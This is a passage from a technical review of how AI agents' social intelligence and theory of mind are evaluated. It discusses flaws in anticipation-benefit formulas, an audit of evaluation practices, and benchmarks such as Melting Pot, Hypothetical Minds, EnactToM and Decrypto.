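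Pac-Man's rewards also have no upper limit, because the score keeps rising as the player completes more levels. The formulas' scaling therefore no longer works.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo judged none of the five games to be a valid test of social intelligence, but concluded that the games generally cover anticipation well. The ranges support that conclusion only weakly, because they measure how much an agent's reward can change when a random player replaces its co-player, and factors other than anticipation can cause that change.

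### The maximum score without prediction

In matching pennies, every agent averages 0 against a random opponent, so the second term of the competitive formula is always 0 and the anticipation benefit is half the agent's reward. If a matcher and a mismatcher both always show heads, the matcher wins every round and gets the maximum benefit of 1/2, even though it would make the same moves against any opponent.

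The proof that 1/2 is attainable uses almost exactly this agent. Since the measure averages over both seats, the agent plays its first move at random and works out its seat from the opponent's move and its own reward. From then on, it always shows heads as the matcher and tails as the mismatcher, regardless of what the opponent does.

The test can also fail to detect an accurate model of an opponent. For example, an agent with a perfect model of an opponent that flips a fair coin has a benefit of 0.

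### Playing badly against the random opponent

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can also raise its benefit by earning less against the random opponent. The table applies the competitive formula to five pairs, using long-run average rewards.

| Agent | Opponent | Reward against opponent | Reward against random agent | Benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defects until the opponent defects, then always cooperates | Always cooperates | 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
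| Always defects | Always cooperates | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Always cooperates | Always cooperates | 1/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperates | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Always defects | Always defects | −1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

The agent in the first row comes from Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's proof that the maximum is 2/3. It exploits the constant cooperator in every round. But a random opponent soon defects, and the agent then cooperates for the rest of the game, which is the worst it can do against random play. The constant defector earns as much against the cooperator and more against the random opponent, yet its benefit is half as large.

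This is unavoidable for the highest scores. An agent that plays as well as possible against the random opponent earns 1/3 against it, and since no reward exceeds 1, that agent's benefit cannot exceed 1/3. An agent with a higher benefit must earn less than 1/3 against the random opponent.

Tit-for-tat, the only agent in the table that responds to every move, has a lower benefit than either constant strategy against the cooperator. The last row suggests that a negative benefit does not necessarily mean failed anticipation. Even an agent that foresees every move of a constant defector can do no better than defect. If it also plays its best against the random opponent, its benefit is −1/3.

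### Rewarding a private convention

The cooperative formula has a similar weakness, which the ten-lever game from the work on Other-Play makes easy to see. Two agents that always pull lever 3 earn 1 each together. With a partner that pulls a lever at random, each earns an average of 0.1. Their cooperative benefit is

¼ (1 + 1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 0.45.

Two agents that both choose the 0.9 lever have a benefit of ¼ (0.9 + 0.9 − 0.09 − 0.09) = 0.405. The measure therefore scores the arbitrary habit higher than the choice that takes an unfamiliar partner into account. If an agent fixed on lever 3 meets one fixed on lever 7, the benefit falls to −0.05. But if a partner fixed on lever 3 is also available, the measure uses the partner that gives the higher benefit, and the agent's score is still 0.45.

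### Comparing two versions of the agent

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo keep the agent the same and change its co-player. A more direct test of anticipation would keep the co-player the same and compare the agent with a version that has no access to the co-player's past moves. The benefit of using the history would then be

*R*₁(*π*₁, *π*₂) − *R*₁(*π*₁ without the history, *π*₂).

The difference is 0 for the matcher that always shows heads, as it should be. But it could also be 0 for a good predictor playing against a mismatcher that always shows heads, if the version without the history had learned to show heads too. We can't tell from a single constant opponent whether an agent anticipates, so the control also needs varied co-players.

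Suppose the mismatcher always shows heads in half the games and always shows tails in the other half. A matcher that copies the mismatcher's last move wins every round after the first and earns close to 1 point a round. Without the history, no matcher can average more than 0. The history therefore adds about 1 point a round for the copying matcher and nothing for a matcher that always shows heads. The anticipation benefit is 1/2 for both matchers because the measure uses each agent's best opponent. Averaging over the two opponents instead would give 1/2 for the copying matcher and 0 for the other.

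For a fair comparison, it is safer to train the agent that lacks the history without it from the start. Blanking the history after training may disrupt the agent's behavior, as probably happened when Petran and Edelkamp blanked their heatmap. A co-player that adapts may also treat the agents with and without the history differently, as Bob did with Ann in Chicken, so a negative difference does not prove that the predictions were wrong.

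Even a clean result would show only that the agent benefits from what its co-player has done. The copying matcher benefits in this way without representing anyone's goals or beliefs, so Aru and colleagues' objection about shortcuts still applies.

### Simple learners among other agents

An earlier experiment shows why a random agent is a poor baseline. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) added other agents to a test designed for one. Each environment had nine cells with randomly generated connections. Two scripted characters, Good and Evil, moved between the cells in a repeating pattern, leaving positive and negative rewards. An agent collected the reward in its cell, and agents in the same cell split it.

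The researchers tested six agents in 100 environments:

- An oracle knew where Good would go next.
- A follower moved to Good's cell if it was next to it, and otherwise moved at random while trying to avoid Evil.
- A random agent chose each move with equal probability.
- Three learners used the reinforcement learning algorithms Q-learning, SARSA and QV-learning. Each kept a table of estimated values for every situation it had met.

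When alone, the oracle did very well, the follower averaged slightly more than 0.5, and the random agent averaged 0. The learners improved slowly and approached the follower's score after 10,000 steps. They did much worse when they competed with other agents.

| Agents in the environment | Steps | Learners' average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One learner alone | 10,000 | Approaching the follower's |
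| All six agents | 10,000 | About the same as the random agent's |
| Three learners and the random agent | 10,000 | Below 0.02 |
| Three learners | 100,000 | Nearly 0.2 for Q-learning and SARSA, about 0.1 for QV-learning |

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues attribute the collapse to the size of the learners' tables. Even if we count only positions, there are at most 9³ = 729 ways to place Good, Evil and one agent in nine cells. With six agents, the maximum is 9⁸, or about 43 million, so the learners met most situations too rarely to learn what to do in them. Strong competition does not explain the collapse, since the learners still did badly after the researchers removed the oracle and the follower.

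A low score in a social environment can thus come from a poor way of storing experience. A random co-player creates many new situations but adds nothing useful to learn, so a learner might get more reward with a regular co-player simply because it sees the same situations more often. The formula would count that difference as a benefit of anticipation.

The researchers also had the agents cooperate by giving each the average of everyone's rewards. With the random agent present, the three learners did worse than when they competed, apparently because the shared reward made it harder to tell which of their own moves had helped. Without the random agent and with more time, the learners did slightly better cooperating than competing, especially SARSA.

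When two Q-learning agents competed as a team against two SARSA agents, the teams did about equally well. Within each team, the better agent averaged about 0.13 and the worse one close to 0. The researchers sorted the teammates by score before averaging, which produces a gap even if luck alone decides who does better, so the gap does not by itself show that the teammates took on different roles.

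Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest that a test of social intelligence might not need very intelligent co-players, since even simple ones made the task much harder. However, a task can become harder without becoming more social. They acknowledge that learners that generalise between similar situations, instead of keeping a separate entry for each, might give different results. The neural networks in the later experiments generalise in this way.

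### Tests that can simulate the agent

Suitable co-players are hard to choose, partly because randomly generated environments almost never contain social behaviour, as Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo point out. Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had earlier described a problem suggesting that some general measures of intelligence might not measure social intelligence accurately. *Extended subdomains* (Alexander, 2021) argues that their problem affects many areas of AI testing, and proposes adding test environments that can simulate the agent being tested. An agent designed for ordinary environments can take such a test unchanged, because it still receives observations and rewards and chooses actions, while the environment runs the simulation.

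In matching pennies, for example, the environment could play the mismatcher by running a copy of the matcher on the same history and showing the opposite face. Any deterministic matcher, however sophisticated, would then lose every round. A matcher that flips a fair coin would average 0 if the copy's flips were independent of its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, the environment could cooperate only when the copy cooperates. A constant cooperator would then earn 1/3 a round on the rescaled payoffs, and a constant defector −1/3.

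These tests include a co-player that responds to the particular agent being tested, which a randomly generated environment is unlikely to provide. But in these tests, the environment predicts the agent's behavior. The coin-flipping matcher does well because it is unpredictable, and the constant cooperator does well without knowing that the environment is simulating it. Alexander's proposal might make a general test more social, but testers would still need to check separately whether the agent predicts its co-players.

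## What current tests of social intelligence measure

A negotiation assistant can get a good deal without predicting how the other person will respond, for example by opening with an offer that most people would accept, so its success doesn't show that it made such a prediction. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, checked how often researchers test these predictions directly.

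### An audit of 113 works

Jiang and Wang collected 113 works from 1999 to 2026, most of them about systems that deal with other agents. They sorted 106 of these works by the question that each one's main evaluation answers. The other seven had no classifiable evaluation.

| Main evaluation | Question it answers | Works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inference of a current state | Can the system tell what another agent currently believes, wants or feels? | 25 |
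| Task success | How well does the system do at its task? | 40 |
| Prediction from recorded actions | What follows an action in recorded data? | 32 |
| Response to an assigned action | How did a person respond to an action that the system or experimenter chose? | 9 |

They call an experiment a direct test of a forecast if it meets three conditions:

1. The system or the experimenter chooses an action.
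2. A real person responds to it.
3. The model forecasts the response from that action and from what it knew beforehand, and the researchers compare the forecast with the response.

Only 2 of the 9 studies in the last row qualify. In one, from 2014, a tutoring program chose at random what a learner would work on next, and a model forecast what the program would then observe. In the other, from 2020, Harold Soh and colleagues randomly assigned people to watch a robot succeed or fail at a task, then forecast how much those people would trust it with other tasks. The other seven either scored no forecast or offered weaker evidence, such as a model's fit to its own training data. All nine come from tutoring or human-robot interaction. Jiang and Wang also checked every experiment in 25 works on language models and found none that met all three conditions.

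Some well-known studies come close to measuring anticipation. Carroll and colleagues tested how well a model trained to imitate human Overcooked players predicted human moves in new data, but the model took only the state of the kitchen as input, so its predictions could not depend on what the agent was about to do. Foerster and colleagues had LOLA agents fit models of their co-players but did not report how accurate the models were.

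Requiring a human response also rules out most experiments in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where the co-players are programs. The count of two is therefore weak evidence about how well agents predict each other.

Jiang and Wang say their counts describe this sample, not the whole field. Language models proposed the classifications, and one author, who knew the hypothesis, then reviewed every entry. The other author independently regraded the decisive cases and agreed on 7 of the 9 grades, including both direct tests. They loosened the written inclusion rule after assembling the sample but didn't add or remove any work. Outside the language-model works, they classified only main evaluations, so they may have missed direct tests in secondary experiments. Their original search missed both direct tests, which they found only when they looked specifically for studies of this kind, so there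 may well be others.

### Observed and assigned actions

Whether actions were recorded or assigned matters because people choose their actions for reasons. For example, negotiators may concede when they already expect agreement. A model trained on their conversations can then learn that agreement follows concessions, even if conceding has no effect on whether they agree.

Suppose half of all counterparts are ready to settle and accept 80% of the time, while the other half accept 20% of the time, and nothing the negotiator does changes these rates. Negotiators can hear who is ready to settle from tone of voice, which the transcripts leave out. They concede to 90% of those who are ready and to 10% of the others. In the transcripts, people therefore accept after 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of concessions, but after only 26% of other moves. A model that learns these figures will predict new transcripts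 well. But if an assistant tossed a coin to decide whether to concede, people would accept 50% of the time either way.

Jiang and Wang write the two quantities as

*P*(*Y* | *h*, *a*)  and  *P*(*Y* | *h*, do(*a*)),

where *h* is the history, *a* the action and *Y* the response. The first is the probability of the response when someone happened to take action *a*, and the second is its probability when the system sets the action to *a*. Recorded data can support the second only if the history contains everything that influenced both the choice and the response, and if the data include enough examples of each action.

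An agent that learns from its own games mostly avoids this problem, because its choices depend only on what it has observed. But if it always makes the same move in a given situation, it can't learn what would have happened after a different move.

### Better prediction with lower reward

The tutoring study also shows that a better forecast can come with a worse policy. *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2014) uses Refraction, a game about fractions in which players split laser beams to power spaceships. A program picks the player's next concept at six points. It is meant to keep players engaged so that they complete more concepts.

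The program models the player as being in one of several hidden states, which it infers from the player's moves. Mandel and colleagues compared models with 5, 10, 15 and 20 states. Models with more states gave higher probabilities to what happened in games they had not trained on, but the estimated reward of the resulting policy peaked sharply at 10 states. They scored both measures on held-out games, so overfitting does not explain the difference.

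The larger models described players better overall but led to weaker choices. One explanation is that a likelihood score counts every observation, whether or not it matters for the decision. A tea-making robot could score well by modelling the exact temperature of lukewarm water, though it only needs to know whether the water has boiled. In matching pennies, improving an estimate from 60% to 70% left the reward unchanged.

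The rewards in this comparison are estimates from past games in which the program chose concepts at random. Mandel and colleagues gave more weight to games whose choices matched those of the policy under evaluation. They did not try the 15-state and 20-state policies on new players for this comparison, but they later tested the policies with the best estimates on 2,000 students. The adaptive policy improved their measure of achievement by 32% over random and expert-designed sequences.

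### A one-turn negotiation experiment

Jiang and Wang propose, but have not run, a direct test for a negotiation assistant:

1. The researchers decide in advance which turn to test and write two messages for it. One concedes an item, and the other repeats the offer with a justification.
2. Three models, trained on other participants, forecast whether this person will accept. One baseline sees only the conversation so far. The other sees only which message the assistant will send. The full model sees both.
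3. A coin toss decides which message the assistant sends.
4. The researchers record whether the person accepts in the next turn (*Y* = 1) or not (*Y* = 0). They score each forecast *p* with the Brier score, (*p* − *Y*)², where lower is better.

The full model has to achieve a lower Brier score than both baselines. Suppose people accept the concession 60% of the time and the justified offer 40% of the time, regardless of the earlier conversation. A full model that has learned these rates averages 0.24. The conversation-only baseline can do no better than forecast 50%, which averages 0.25, so the full model beats it without using any information about the individual. But the message-only baseline also averages 0.24, so the full model does not beat it.

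This experiment tests only the next reply. It would not show that the forecasts get the assistant a better deal.

### Reward among unfamiliar co-players in Melting Pot

Task success was the largest category in the audit. Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games, measures task success. It has more than 50 training environments and more than 250 test scenarios (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond the high score*). Each scenario combines an environment with a group of pre-programmed co-players. The score is the tested agents' average reward, rescaled so that 1 matches the best baseline and 0 the worst.

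An agent can score well on a test of social intelligence without anticipating what other agents will do. Twenty-three teams entered a Melting Pot contest, whose final phase tested entries on 51 scenarios the teams had not seen. The organisers reported that the winner used a hard-coded policy tailored to particular environments. Tešić and colleagues then estimated each entry's cooperative abilities from its scores and from labels describing what each scenario demands. The top entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that demanded none of these abilities, and some lower-scoring entries had higher estimated cooperative abilities.

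*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports on a contest that applied the same approach to language-model agents, with tasks such as haggling and coordinating on which pub to visit. Attributing a high score in this contest to anticipation would also require further evidence.

### Hypothetical Minds and its ablations

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, provide some evidence of this kind for Melting Pot. They built an agent on the language model GPT-4 that explicitly predicts its co-players and tested it in 30 scenarios across four games. One of these, Running With Scissors, is rock-paper-scissors on a map. Players collect resources that stand for the three options, and their collections decide who wins when they meet. The agent works as follows:

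1. It writes a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, such as "always plays rock".
2. It predicts the opponent's next play from this hypothesis and from the best earlier ones.
3. After the encounter, it updates each hypothesis's value *V* to *V* + 0.3(*r* − *V*), where *r* is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one.
4. It plans around the best hypothesis whose value has reached 0.7. If there is none, it uses the newest.

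A hypothesis that starts at 0 passes the threshold only after four correct predictions in a row, which raise its value to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76. One mistake then cuts it to 0.23.

In the two-player version of Running With Scissors, Hypothetical Minds earned more reward than every comparison agent in all nine scenarios. One comparison agent had the same components, except that it planned without hypotheses about its opponent. Hypothetical Minds' reward was near zero or negative while it gathered information and became consistently high once a hypothesis had passed the threshold.

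Cross and colleagues also tested the agent with parts removed. It performed worse without the step that scores hypotheses by their predictions. Showing the model its best earlier hypotheses so that it could refine them helped most against an opponent that always plays the best response to the agent's last move. A version that scored and refined hypotheses without prompts about the opponent's strategy did well against adaptive opponents but poorly against fixed ones.

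These ablations are better evidence of anticipation than the total score, because the agent selects hypotheses by how well they predict. But keeping old hypotheses also gives the agent a memory of its past guesses, and the biggest improvement came from keeping any old hypotheses at all. Memory may account for part of the benefit, as with the foraging agent's heatmap. Jiang and Wang also note that the paper never reports how often the agent's predictions were right.

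Simple rules can beat many of the individual opponents. An agent can beat an opponent that always plays rock just by repeating whichever move has scored best. A fixed cycle of rock, scissors, paper beats the opponent that counters the agent's last move in every round after the first, without observing that opponent. But the same cycle only breaks even against constant rock. An agent therefore has to adapt to do well against the whole set, though it could do so by trying several rules and keeping the one that scores best.

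In the prisoner's dilemma, an older reinforcement learning method earned more reward overall than Hypothetical Minds. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat can score highly in this game without identifying the partner's strategy. They suggest that the older method may have earned more just by collecting resources more efficiently.

### Questions about stories

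Most theory-of-mind tests for language models are written versions of tasks like the Sally-Anne test, in which the model reads a story and answers a question about what a character believes. On one measure for false-belief stories in *OmniToM* (2026), GPT-5 scored 88.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 96.3, compared with 54.7 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

In story-based tests of theory of mind, a model may have to predict what a character will do. But the characters never respond to the model, so it doesn't have to choose its own actions based on that prediction. It may not need to track the characters' beliefs either. In 2023, Tomer Ullman found that trivial changes to such stories made language models fail.

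In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. They argue that people who can predict someone will normally use the prediction, but that researchers cannot assume this of language models. To test this, they had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move, and separately prompted each model to predict that move.

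The table shows how many points per round each player lost compared with perfect play. Random play loses 1 point per round. The last column shows how many points each player would have lost by playing the best response to its own predictions.

| Player | Correct predictions | Points lost | Points lost if it had followed its predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple learner with a table of values | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
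| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama-2 predicted its opponent almost perfectly but played about as badly as chance. The DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason at length before answering, played well but predicted poorly. Llama-3 70B, a later model, lost 0.24 points a round, three times as much as the simple learner, even when the researchers told it what its opponent was about to play. All these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the experiment shows why a test needs to measure both prediction and play, since a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

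Good play in this game does not require anticipation either. The simple learner chose its moves from a table of how much each had earned, and made its predictions from a separate count. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because their definition of functional theory of mind requires an agent to adapt but not to model its partner.

Prompting a model to think about its partner also does not show that it predicts the partner. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran 2,700 simulated games in which one language-model agent offered another a share of $10. Some agents first had to consider the other's beliefs, desires and intentions. The researchers scored how closely the offers and decisions matched human norms, but not whether the agents were right about each other. An agent told to be fair could match the norm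 by always offering half. The paper reports that theory-of-mind prompts improved the match, but a footnote adds that the effects of reasoning method mostly disappear in a stricter statistical analysis.

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) report in the preface to the *ToM4AI 2026* workshop proceedings that Geoff Bird of the University of Oxford called on researchers to abandon inadequate tests. One alternative is a single task that asks test-takers about beliefs and requires them to act on those beliefs.

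### Telling partners what they need to know

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 300 tasks in a simulated 3D household. Agents have different private information, may be unable to enter some rooms and can send only a limited number of messages. For example, one agent might have to put a bowl on a table and make sure another agent, who can't see the table, knows it is there. The researchers record whether the team completes the physical task and then ask the agents what the others know.

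The paper's headline result is that seven models scored 0% on acting but averaged 45% on answering in the harder half of the tasks. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the 0% counts only tasks that a team completed in all three attempts, while the 45% is an average over single attempts. The table compares averages for both.

| Model | Standard tasks: acting | Standard tasks: answering | Hard tasks: acting | Hard tasks: answering |
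| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

A large gap remains on the hard tasks, but on the standard tasks both Gemini models acted correctly more often than they answered correctly. The way Juneja and colleagues produced the hard tasks may explain much of the difference between the two sets. An AI agent wrote new tasks after seeing examples, and leading models had failed to complete 90% of the examples for the hard set and 80% of those for the standard set. This selects for tasks that are hard to carry out rather than tasks with hard questions.

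The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone knew all the private information, so poor navigation alone is unlikely to explain the failures. They traced 93% of a sample of failed attempts to coordination problems, such as not telling a partner something it needed to know. But the fact that agents can complete these tasks with full information suggests that they could often succeed by sharing everything they know, without working out who needs what. Tight limits on messages make this harder, so tasks with such limits should test theory of mind better.

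### Decrypto

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts Decrypto, a board game about secret messages, for language models. Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, Alice receives a code of three different digits, such as 2-3-4, and gives a public hint for each digit, here "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and an eavesdropper, Eve, both guess the code. Eve doesn't know the keywords, but she sees all past hints and codes. Once "lightning" and "Zeus" have both stood for 3, she can easily guess that another hint about storms also stands for 3.

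Alice and Bob lose if Bob gets two codes wrong or Eve gets two right, and win if they survive eight turns. Alice therefore needs hints that Bob will understand and Eve won't. Lupu and colleagues show mathematically that Bob plays best if he considers what Alice believes about Eve's beliefs, which is second-order theory of mind.

A pair can do well without any of this. Some simple players use only word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place related words close together. Alice picks a hint from the 16 words closest to the keyword, and Bob matches each hint to the closest keyword. Neither considers what Eve knows. When both used the same embeddings, they outperformed every language-model team in the comparison, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

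As in Hanabi, the shared convention failed with strangers. In replays of ten recorded games with a human Alice, the embedding players lost all ten as Bob. Human Bobs had won 40% of these games, and Claude 3.7, the best language model tested, won 17%. Playing Eve is easier. Human teams won 20% of games against one embedding player, and the same share against DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7. With only ten human games, small differences mean little, and newer models have since replaced all of these.

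A more recent result suggests that predicting other players can help an agent win. *ToM2Vec* trains an agent to predict its partner's reasoning. This method had significantly higher win rates than other methods in 7 of 10 comparisons, which covered both Bob's role and Eve's.

Lupu and colleagues also asked models about beliefs during the game. In one test, Eve guesses the keywords, learns the real ones and then has to say what another eavesdropper would have guessed without seeing the real ones. An easy version accepts any answer other than the real keywords. Most models passed it, but a model can do so without working out what the other eavesdropper would think. In the strict version, the answer had to match Eve's earlier guess, and no model managed this more than 10% of the time.

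In another test, Alice gave her hints and then predicted Eve's guess. Eve guessed the code correctly about 52% of the time, but every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that she would be right on nearly every turn. They did so even on the first turn, when Eve had no past hints and had to guess among 24 possible codes. The models seem to have ignored that Eve could not see the keywords. If they did expect her to guess the code, they should have chosen different hints.

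This test nearly meets Jiang and Wang's three conditions. Alice chooses an action and predicts Eve's response, and the researchers compare her prediction with what Eve does. The test would meet all three conditions if a person played Eve.
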